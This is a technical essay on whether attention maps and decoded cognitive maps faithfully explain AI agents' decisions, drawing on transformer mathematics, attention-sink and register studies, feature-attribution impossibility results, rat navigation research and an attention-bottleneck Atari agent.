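# Attention maps and cognitive maps as explanations of an agent's decisions

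## What the two kinds of map are, and what counts as explaining a decision

An attention map is a picture of the weights a neural network gives to different parts of its input. A cognitive map is an internal representation of the layout of an environment, which an animal, a person or a machine can use to find its way. The two ideas developed separately, the first in machine translation and image captioning and the second in the study of rats in mazes. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use both to explain agents' decisions, presenting a map alongside an action as the reason the agent took it.

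An agent here is any system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or a robot that drives along corridors. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Many agents learn their policy by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward (Saulières, 2026). Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as a camera view, so memory is useful. When the policy is a deep neural network, nobody can read it as a set of rules, which is why people want explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by what they explain: a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given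 situation.

### From attention weights to a picture

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design used in today's large language models. Its form of attention is now the most common. A transformer handles its input as a list of vectors (tokens), one for each word or word fragment, or for each square patch of an image. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query works like a search term, the key is like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that the layer passes on.

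Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a door, some wall and some floor. To update one position, the layer takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key of each patch, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. It then divides each number by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. (If the components of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large numbers would stall training.) Next comes the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for door, wall and floor give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the layer multiplies each patch's value vector by its weight and adds the three together. With all queries, keys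 and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention map shows the weights, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and leaves out the value vectors.

An attention map also shows only some of the weights. The original transformer ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel in every attention layer, and its encoder alone had six layers. Vaswani and colleagues looked at the weights of individual heads and found that many seemed to reflect the grammar or meaning of a sentence. They mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and gave examples but did not test the idea.

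Researchers were drawing attention weights as pictures before the transformer was invented. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a network that wrote captions for photographs. It encoded each photograph as a grid of 14 by 14 locations and, for every word of the caption, computed 196 weights that summed to one. To draw a map, they enlarged the grid of weights by a factor of 16 to match the 224-pixel image, then blurred it. The soft glow over an object therefore comes from the enlarging and blurring. Each weight belongs to a unit that takes in a wide area of the photograph, overlapping heavily with its neighbours' areas. Xu and colleagues praised the result because the learned alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition", a judgement that depends on the viewers as much as on the network.

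The common method for vision transformers is different. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) takes the last layer's attention weights between each patch and a summary token (an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image), averages them over the heads and arranges them in a grid. For networks without a summary token, it averages over all the queries instead. Other methods combine layers. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), attention rollout assumes that each layer mixes its inputs linearly in proportion to the weights, and traces those mixtures back to the input, while attention flow treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow. So one decision by one network can have several attention maps, depending on the method used.

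Bright patches in these maps can also mislead, because the brightness of some has little to do with what a viewer sees at that spot. Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers reuse patches with redundant content, such as blank background, to hold information about the whole image. Baxevanakis and colleagues checked this finding and confirmed that, in the largest DINOv2 model, these artifact patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to sit in areas with little information.

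A saliency map may look just like an attention map, but its starting point is the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the score $S_c$ that a classifier gives to a class $c$ for an image $I_0$, and computes the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A small change moves the score most at pixels with a large derivative. For an agent, the score of an action such as "turn left" replaces the class score. Raw maps of this kind tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses a late layer of a convolutional network. It averages the gradient of the score over each channel of that layer to get that channel's importance weight, sums the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. Other saliency methods alter the input piece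 by piece and record how the output changes, without using gradients.

A saliency map is computed for a specific output, so "left" and "right" each have their own map. A policy that scores both actions in a single pass has only one set of attention weights for the two, because the softmax that produces the weights doesn't depend on which action is being explained. Saliency maps are still not automatically trustworthy. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around one image, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change, such as removing a door from the scene.

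### Cognitive maps, from rats to machines

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in a 1948 paper. The dominant theory then explained a rat's path through a maze as a chain of learned responses to stimuli. Tolman pointed to behaviour that fitted this theory badly. The book chapter *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) summarises the evidence. Rats found short-cuts, and well-fed rats that had wandered about a maze without any reward still learned routes through it. Tolman concluded that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. Histories often treat his paper as a founding text of cognitive psychology, although Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading projects later ideas back onto it.

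In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons in the rat's hippocampus, now known as place cells, that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells still fire there when the animal faces another way or when someone removes landmarks. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory of the cognitive map on them in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, and they took the word "map" much more literally than Tolman had. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, their map is Euclidean, absolute, centred on the world instead of the animal's body, and innate.

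In a summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe the map as a set of place representations, joined by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. They contrast it with two simpler ways of navigating. A guidance strategy picks out an object to approach or avoid, such as a light. An orientation strategy specifies a movement of the body, such as a 90° right turn at the corner. Unlike either strategy, a map lets an animal head for a place it cannot currently perceive, by any open route. The three strategies often produce identical behaviour, and a rat that turns right at the corner could be following any of them.

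That overlap has led to a long dispute about what counts as a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, found two main definitions. For Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel, a cognitive map is a powerful memory of landmarks that makes novel short-cuts possible. For Charles Gallistel, it is any representation of space that an animal uses to plan its movements, so nearly every animal has one. Bennett judged the experiments by the stricter first definition and listed three simpler explanations for an apparent short-cut. The animal may have taken that path before, it may have kept a running total of its own movements (path integration, or dead reckoning) without needing to remember landmarks, or it may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and moved towards it. No study in the survey, which covered insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans, had ruled out all three,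 and Bennett recommended dropping the term.

Researchers still argue about the geometry of cognitive maps. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, reserve "map" for a representation that gives each place coordinates in a common space, and use "cognitive graph" for a network of places joined by paths, with no global frame of reference. People remember corners as closer to right angles than they were and can learn to navigate virtual buildings with impossible geometry, which suggests that they use a graph. But in a more recent experiment, *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (2026), participants who had explored an impossible space incorrectly drew something close to an ordinary Euclidean layout. Peer and colleagues think that people have both kinds of representation. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure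 of the mammalian cognitive map*, reviews recordings from rodents and finds a patchwork of fragments, some more metric than others, rather than the single accurate map that the classical theory predicted. Dhein (2023) doubts that the definition is the main issue, and attributes the persistence of the debate to differences between the competing research groups.

For artificial agents, it is convenient to use the broad sense, in which a cognitive map is an internal representation of an environment's layout that can support navigation. The demanding sense is still useful as a test, and it is easier to apply to a machine than to a honeybee, because an experimenter can look up whether a simulated agent ever took a given path in training and can delete every landmark from the scene.

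In AI the name covers three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

- A *built-in map* is a component that engineers put into the agent, for instance a grid that the agent fills with walls and free space as it moves. Its existence is not in question. Whether the rest of the policy relies on it is.
- A *decoded map* is one that researchers extract from the activity of a network that nobody designed to hold a map, as they have done with navigation agents that have no vision. The tool is a probe, a small model trained to read some fact out of internal activity. Baxevanakis and colleagues use a simple one on vision transformers: a single linear layer that takes the vector for one patch and predicts where in the image the patch came from.
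- A *written map* is one that the agent produces as output, such as a sketch or a list of rooms and doors in the text of a language model. It may reflect whatever steers the agent's movements, or the agent may have composed it separately.

A decoded map is the easiest of the three to read too much into. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin say that scientists find statistical correlations between neural recordings and, say, an animal's location, and then assume the brain itself uses the decoded content in the task. They argue that the cognitive map is a capacity that itself needs explaining, and that calling it the explanation leaves open who or what reads the map. They quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's 1935 objection: "The charts do not control the movements of the ship". A probe has the same problem. It shows that someone with access to the network's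 activity could work out where the agent is, but the policy might not use that information.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example of one that is only plausible comes from a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. The text will sound right, but nothing ties it to the decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

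Distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility rules out some familiar kinds of evidence for faithfulness. People cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The 2015 captioning maps matched human intuition well, but this is evidence only of their plausibility. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map misrepresents what the model used. A mechanism is also not necessarily interpretable just because it is part of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers had assumed this of attention, and that later work cast doubt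 on the assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests for measuring it, which they traced to three assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently is unfaithful. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should change little when the input and output barely change. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps depend on it because they give each part its own brightness and cannot show how parts act in combination.

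All three assumptions are shaky, and Jacovi and Goldberg report them without endorsing them. The model assumption fails for ordinary software, because two sorting programs can return the same list for every input but work by different steps. Linearity fails whenever two things matter only together, as with a traffic light and the arrow painted on the lane beneath it. The assumptions are still useful because each yields tests that an explanation can fail. Linearity leads to erasure, in which the experimenter deletes the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and checks that it doesn't. Two scores generalise this test. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked parts are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those parts alone reproduce the output.

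Jacovi and Goldberg's last argument is against pass-or-fail verdicts on faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to be useful is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. A determined critic can always find such an input, and much of the literature consisted of critics doing so. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space. The proposal is sensible, but it shifts the burden to whoever offers the explanation, who must give a number for how faithful it is and state which cases that number covers.

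### A robot turns left

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, reaches a junction and turns left. Its attention map for that moment highlights a door on the left, which fits several explanations equally well. The robot might have turned left because it was heading for the door, as a viewer might conclude. It might have used the door only to recognise the junction, where it always turns left out of habit. It might have turned because of a stripe on the floor, with the door playing no part. Or it might have turned after a fixed distance, and would have done so even with its camera covered.

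An intervention can separate these accounts, whereas further inspection of the map will not. To intervene is to deliberately change one thing in the scene, the input or the network and record what else changes. For example, removing the door tests whether it was necessary for the turn, and removing everything else tests whether the door alone was sufficient.

| Change to the scene | Robot heads for the door | Door marks the junction, left is a habit | Turn depends on a floor stripe |
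|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the door | No left turn | No left turn | Left turn |
| Remove everything except the door | Left turn | Left turn | No left turn |
| Move the door to the right-hand side | Right turn | Left turn | Left turn |

The two removals reveal whether the robot relies on the floor stripe, but they cannot distinguish between the other two accounts. The door is necessary and sufficient in both, so an erasure test would give the attention map the highest score either way. Only moving the door shows whether the robot follows what O'Keefe and Nadel call a guidance strategy or an orientation strategy. A viewer who confuses the two will mispredict what the robot does in the next building, where the door is on the right.

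Testing for necessity can also miss features the robot uses. Suppose it uses both the door and the stripe, and either alone would be enough. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so the robot's reliance on them shows up only when both are removed. Removing features can also mislead because a corridor with everything blanked out except one door is unlike anything in training. If the robot then stops, the cause may be the unfamiliar image rather than the loss of something it relied on.

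Activation patching intervenes inside the network, which can avoid part of this trouble. The experimenter runs the policy on two ordinary scenes, one with the door on the left and one with it on the right, and records the network's internal activity in both. The experimenter then reruns the left-door scene, but overwrites the activity at one or more positions in a chosen layer with the activity from the right-door run. If the output flips from left to right, the overwritten activity carried the information that determined the turn. Both camera images are ordinary, but patching may still put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. Patching tests whether the action depends on information about the door, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

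For the attention map to explain the turn, the policy must have used the door itself, not merely whatever information earlier layers had stored at that patch. It must have used the door as the viewer supposes, as something to head for. Changing the door must also change the action as this account predicts, at enough junctions to show where the explanation holds and where it fails. A cognitive map has to meet the same conditions. If a probe finds a floor plan in the robot's memory with the charging station to the left, the plan explains the turn only if the robot uses it to steer. Moving the station to the right in that memory, without changing the building, should then make the robot turn right.

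## Evidence from mathematics: why attention weight and influence can differ

An attention map leaves out the value vectors, yet an input's share of a layer's output depends on them as well as on the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by rewriting the formula for one head. Its output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

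where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to input $x_j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that input's value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has transformed it. Input $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing.

This happens in trained networks. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through the language model BERT and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the marker separating two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The lengths explain why, since the marker's weight tended to be largest when $f(x)$ was shortest and there was least to pass on. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for the marker, but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

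Vector length is a better guide to influence on a decision than attention weight, but it is still imperfect. A long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use, and two long vectors can cancel out.

### Three regions and a left turn

Take an agent with a single attention layer that looks at an image in three regions and turns left if its score for "turn left" is above zero. The weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The regions' value vectors push the score by 0, 5 and −1 per unit of weight, so the score is

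$$0.7\times 0+0.2\times 5+0.1\times(-1)=0.9$$

and the agent turns left. The attention map is brightest over the first region, which contributes nothing.

Whether the first region is therefore irrelevant depends on the test. An experimenter can set the region's value to zero and leave the weights unchanged, or remove the region, which makes the softmax rescale the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1.

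| Region | Weight | Push | Score after blanking its value | Score after removing it and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.125 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

Blanking the first region changes nothing. Removing it raises the weights of the other two regions to 2/3 and 1/3, and the score more than triples. Removing the second region leaves the first and third with weights of 0.875 and 0.125, and the agent no longer turns left.

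A little algebra shows what the two tests measure. Write $s$ for the original score and $v_k$ for the push of region $k$. Then

$$\text{blanking: } \Delta s=-\alpha_k v_k,\qquad \text{removing: } \Delta s=\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(s-v_k)$$

Blanking compares a region's push with zero, and removal compares it with the current score. The first region's push is zero, so blanking it leaves the score unchanged, but removing it raises the score because its weight goes to regions with a higher average push. If a region's push were exactly 0.9, the current score, blanking it would lower the score and removing it would leave the score unchanged.

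In one sense, the weight itself is the influence. With the weights held fixed, each extra unit of push in the first region would move the score by 0.7, more than a unit anywhere else. But painting over part of a camera image changes the keys as well as the values, so the weights change too, and none of the numbers in the table necessarily predicts the result. Experiments on whole attention heads involve a similar choice of intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that some researchers set a head's output to zero, while others replace it with its average over a dataset. The claim that a region influenced the turn is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

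### Attention sinks

A trained network can give 0.7 of its attention to an input that contributes nothing, probably because softmax weights must add up to 1. Even when a head has no useful information to add, its weight must go somewhere, and weight on an input with a near-zero value barely changes the output. Researchers call a position that attracts a disproportionate share of attention from many queries an attention sink.

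Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models can solve some tasks only by concentrating attention at some positions on a token that carries no content, called a sink. In the task studied, one token in a sequence is a trigger. At the trigger the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the fixed first token, which carries no content, and everywhere else it must output zero. Any single-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. If some weight stayed on ordinary tokens, the layer could output zero only by shrinking their values to almost nothing, and it could not then output their average at the trigger. The theorem is weaker for deeper networks, guaranteeing a sink in at least one layer at some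 position. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. The task is artificial, but it imitates attention heads found in real language models, including one in Gemma 7B that acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

Attention sinks that look alike on an attention map can have different effects. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in trained vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them did almost nothing. A second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position.

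Interventions distinguished the two kinds of sink. Zeroing the value of a do-nothing sink barely changed the network's final representation of the image, while removing the attention to it was much more disruptive. The first region in the worked example follows this pattern. With broadcast sinks, both interventions changed the representation substantially. But when Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value with one from the sink in a different image, the representation changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value, which suggests that the signal is largely the same across images. So a bright spot may matter a good deal to the network even though a viewer can learn very little from it about what mattered in a particular image.

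### Background patches that store something else

In vision transformers, attention sinks often fall on blank background, in patches that large models reuse to hold information about the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, identified these patches by their unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens were outliers with a length above 150, while most of the others were under 100. Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens. A classifier predicted a patch's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. On a benchmark of car types, accuracy was 10.8% from an ordinary token and 85.2% from an outlier. Attention weight on an outlier patch is therefore mostly weight on a summary of the whole image, rather than on the background at that location.

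The location of the outliers matters little to the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons. By copying those neurons' peak activity to a chosen patch and zeroing it elsewhere, the researchers could move the outliers and the bright spots on the attention map, even arranging them in the shape of a heart. When they moved the outliers to an extra blank token outside the image, the map became clean and the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed at 71.3%. Zeroing the activity altogether cut accuracy by about 20%, which shows that the network needed the stored information.

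Darcet and colleagues addressed the outliers by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The outliers then disappear from the patches and the maps become smoother. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out that this moves the problem rather than solving it. Fesser and colleagues found that the registers become sinks themselves, again of both kinds. Since a register has no place in the image, a map laid over the image leaves out whatever weight the registers receive. Cleaner maps are also not evidence of better decisions. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues made a robot policy's maps readable with registers and related changes, but had no evidence that the policy succeeded more often.

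### Mixing between positions

After the first layer, even an ordinary patch's vector no longer represents that patch alone. Each attention layer adds to every position a mixture of the values from other positions, and the next layer attends to the result. In the last layer, a weight on "the wall patch" is therefore a weight on a vector that began as the wall patch but now also contains information from the door, the floor and everything else.

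In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT by using gradients to calculate how strongly each internal vector responds to small changes in each input word. The word at a given position accounted for a median of 30.6% of its own vector's total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Yet a linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still recover 93% of the words from the last layer. So a probe that recovers a word from its vector does not show that the vector mainly reflects that word, because most of the vector's sensitivity may be to other words.

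Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, tested the mixing in images by feeding the same pixels to DINOv2 models twice, once within the full picture and once within a smaller crop, and measuring how far each patch's vector moved. In the two models with registers, the vectors of background patches 4 to 8 pixels from an object moved 16% and 27% more than expected for their position in the image, and the excess was near zero beyond 16 pixels. In the models without registers, the apparent effect of nearby objects disappeared once they controlled for position. Cropping also changes each patch's position signal, and patches that close to an object may contain a few of its pixels, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the object's influence. It does show that identical pixels can have different representations, and that some of the difference depends on what is next to them.

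### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing by tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, began with the residual connection, the path that carries each layer's input forward and adds it to the layer's output. To account for it, they averaged each layer's attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ (itself an average over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplied the layers together:

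$$A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,W^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input $j$ has reached position $i$ by layer $L$.

An example is a two-layer network whose tokens are a door patch, a wall patch and a summary token. In the first layer, the wall patch gives 0.8 of its attention to the door and 0.2 to itself, while the summary token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary token gives all its attention to the wall, so the last layer's map shows only the wall. Rollout combines both layers and assigns half of each token's weight to its own previous state. After the first layer, the wall patch is therefore 0.4 door and 0.6 wall. After the second, the summary token is 0.2 door, 0.3 wall and 0.5 itself, so the door appears on the rollout map.

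On a small grammar model, rollout agreed with the effects of blanking out words much better than the last layer's raw weights (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.29), although on a sentiment classifier neither rollout nor raw attention correlated above 0.13 with gradients. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the feed-forward layers and the value vectors, so in the three-region example the first region would still be brightest. It assumes that attention and the residual path count equally, and averaging over heads counts a head that has no effect as much as one that does. No entry can be negative, so evidence against an action looks the same as evidence for it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout, like the raw weights, gives every output the same map. *Interior interpretability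 with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention would spread information, not of how the network's internal vectors evolve.

### Different weights, same output

The weights in the three-region example were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give

$$0.1\times 0+0.3\times 5+0.6\times(-1)=0.9$$

which is the same score from a map with its brightest region in a different place. Brunner and colleagues proved that this freedom is common. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely, and showed that for long inputs it does not.

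The proof works by counting dimensions. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ transformed value vectors, and $d_v$ the length of a value vector within the head. $T$ has rank at most $d_v$, so if $n>d_v$, some nonzero changes $\tilde a$ to a row of weights satisfy $\tilde a T=0$ and leave the output the same. The new weights must also add up to 1, which removes one more dimension, so the condition becomes $n>d_v+1$. The weights must not be negative either, but softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough change in an allowed direction keeps them positive. The exception is a row with nearly all its weight on one input, which may leave no room for such a change. BERT's heads have $d_v=64$, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. It would also apply to an image cut into 14 by 14 patches, if the heads were the same size.

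In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that a head cannot produce every set of weights. It computes its weights from queries and keys with a limited number of dimensions, which restricts the rank of the score matrix before the softmax. A head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that Brunner and colleagues constructed. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, though still often not unique.

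The result is also limited to individual inputs. The permitted changes to the attention weights depend on the value vectors, which depend on the input, so a second set of weights that preserves the output for one image will generally fail on the next. The proof shows that a particular map was not necessary for the output it accompanied, but it does not show that a network could use different maps on every input and behave identically.

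Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the three-region example, it is about 0, 0.17 and −0.03 for both sets of weights. The bright but empty first region drops to zero, and the third region's value is negative because its contribution opposes the turn. In BERT, the peak on the separator marker also disappeared. One drawback is that effective attention values are no longer shares that add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to fix this with a different projection.

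### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that score each input feature's contribution to a model's output. They call a method complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

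Now suppose a user wants to know whether the score for "left" rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any test based only on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over models, which is no better than guessing. The reason is that completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the input in question. One can fix how a model behaves near the input and then bend it further away until the attribution takes any value one likes. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can thus receive the same number. The theorem needs features that can vary, a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to bend, which ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't hold for purely linear models.

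These theorems do not cover attention weights, because the weights add up to 1 whatever the output is, so they are not complete, and because they depend on a network's internal workings as well as on the function it computes. Being outside the theorems does not make attention weights reliable. Gradients are also outside them, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients give correct results for small enough changes. Attention weights have no such guarantee, and the three-region example shows that the largest weight can fall on a region that has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then changing the feature and running the model, many times if necessary.

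A later theorem is more relevant to maps used as rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. If a door always has a sign beside it, one training run may produce a robot that uses the door and another a robot that uses the sign. A faithful map would rank the door higher for the first robot and the sign higher for the second.

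### When weights do track influence

Attention weights are a reasonable guide to influence under fairly strict conditions. They should come from the model's only attention layer, or at least its first, so that each position still stands for one piece of the input. The value vectors should also push the decision by similar amounts. If every region pushes by the same amount $v$, blanking region $k$ lowers the score by $\alpha_k v$, so ranking regions by weight also ranks them by influence. But removing a region and rescaling the remaining weights changes nothing in this case, because the weighted average of the other regions is still $v$.

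Measurements are consistent with the mathematical argument that attention weight and influence can differ. In Abnar and Zuidema's grammar model, the correlation between raw attention weights and the effect of blanking out words was 0.69 for first-layer weights and 0.10 for second-layer weights. In BERT, attention weights and vector lengths were almost unrelated for ordinary words, so vector length does not systematically cancel their weights as it does for the separator marker.

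A very small weight is also safer to interpret than a large one. If $\alpha_k$ is practically zero, region $k$ contributes practically nothing through that head, unless its value vector is extremely large. The region may still affect the decision through another head, another layer or the residual path, and a change in its appearance could raise its weight. An engineer has to build the agent so that everything it sees passes through one attention layer to rule out the other routes.

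## Evidence from agents built to see only through attention

The strongest case for treating attention as an explanation is the bottleneck argument. If everything an agent sees had to pass through one attention layer, almost no information from a low-weight region could reach the decision. The agent's design would then ensure that the attention map showed which parts of the screen were available to the decision, whether or not viewers found the map convincing.

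The argument supports stronger conclusions about dark regions than about bright ones, because the agent had no access to what was in a dark region but may not have used what was in a bright one. It holds only if there is no other route from the screen to the action, each position in the attention layer stands for one place at one moment, and the small weights do not add up to something important.

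### An Atari agent with a bottleneck

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that sees only through attention and trained it on 57 Atari games, one game at a time.

1. A *vision core* processes the current frame, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce it to a grid of 27 by 20 cells. A recurrent layer then combines each cell with information stored from earlier frames, leaving 128 numbers per cell.
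2. The agent splits those numbers into a key of 8 and a value vector of 120.
3. It appends to both the same 64 numbers, called the *spatial basis*, which encode the cell's position. Without them, adding up values from across the screen would lose track of where things were.
4. A small network produces four queries, one for each attention head, from the state of the *controller*. The controller is a second recurrent network with its own memory, and the queries come from its state at the previous step.
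5. Each head takes the dot product of its query with all 540 keys, applies the softmax to get weights $A_{ij}$, and adds up the value vectors: $a=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}V_{ij}$. The result is an *answer vector* of 184 numbers.
6. The controller receives the four answers and the four queries, along with the agent's last action and last reward. Its output gives the probability of each action and an estimate of future reward.

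Mott and colleagues call the queries top-down because they depend on the controller's memory and not on the current frame. A query can match content, such as anything that looks like a ghost, a position, such as the area in front of the player's car, or both. When they replaced these queries with fixed ones, the median score over seven games fell from 541.1% to 274.7% of human level. But in Seaquest, the agent scored 1,435.9% with fixed queries and 28.2% with top-down ones.

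The bottleneck did not generally make the agent worse at playing. Its median score over all 57 games was 407.1% of human level, compared with 284.5% for a feedforward baseline without attention. The baseline also had a deeper vision network and no memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But in some games the attention agent barely learned to play. It scored 12.3% in Chopper Command (baseline 5,885.2%), 2.1% in Battle Zone (baseline 151.9%), and below 1% in Kangaroo (baseline 178.9%) and Tennis (baseline 307.4%). One possible reason is that the agent must already be attending to an object when the reward arrives to learn that the object matters.

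### Three tests of the maps

In the first test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the image of Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where fish never appear. The fish existed only as pixels, so shots could not destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away, then turned back and fired again when the fish was still there. The fish influenced the agent's actions, and in this design it could do so only through attention. However, an agent without attention might also have fired at the fish, and the test did not include one for comparison.

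The second test compared the maps with blur-based saliency, which blurs one small spot at a time and records how much the output changes. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, judged by eye, one head's map matched the spots that affected the choice of action, and another head's map matched the spots that affected the estimate of future reward. This suggests that a bright region in the second head's map may have little to do with the action the agent took.

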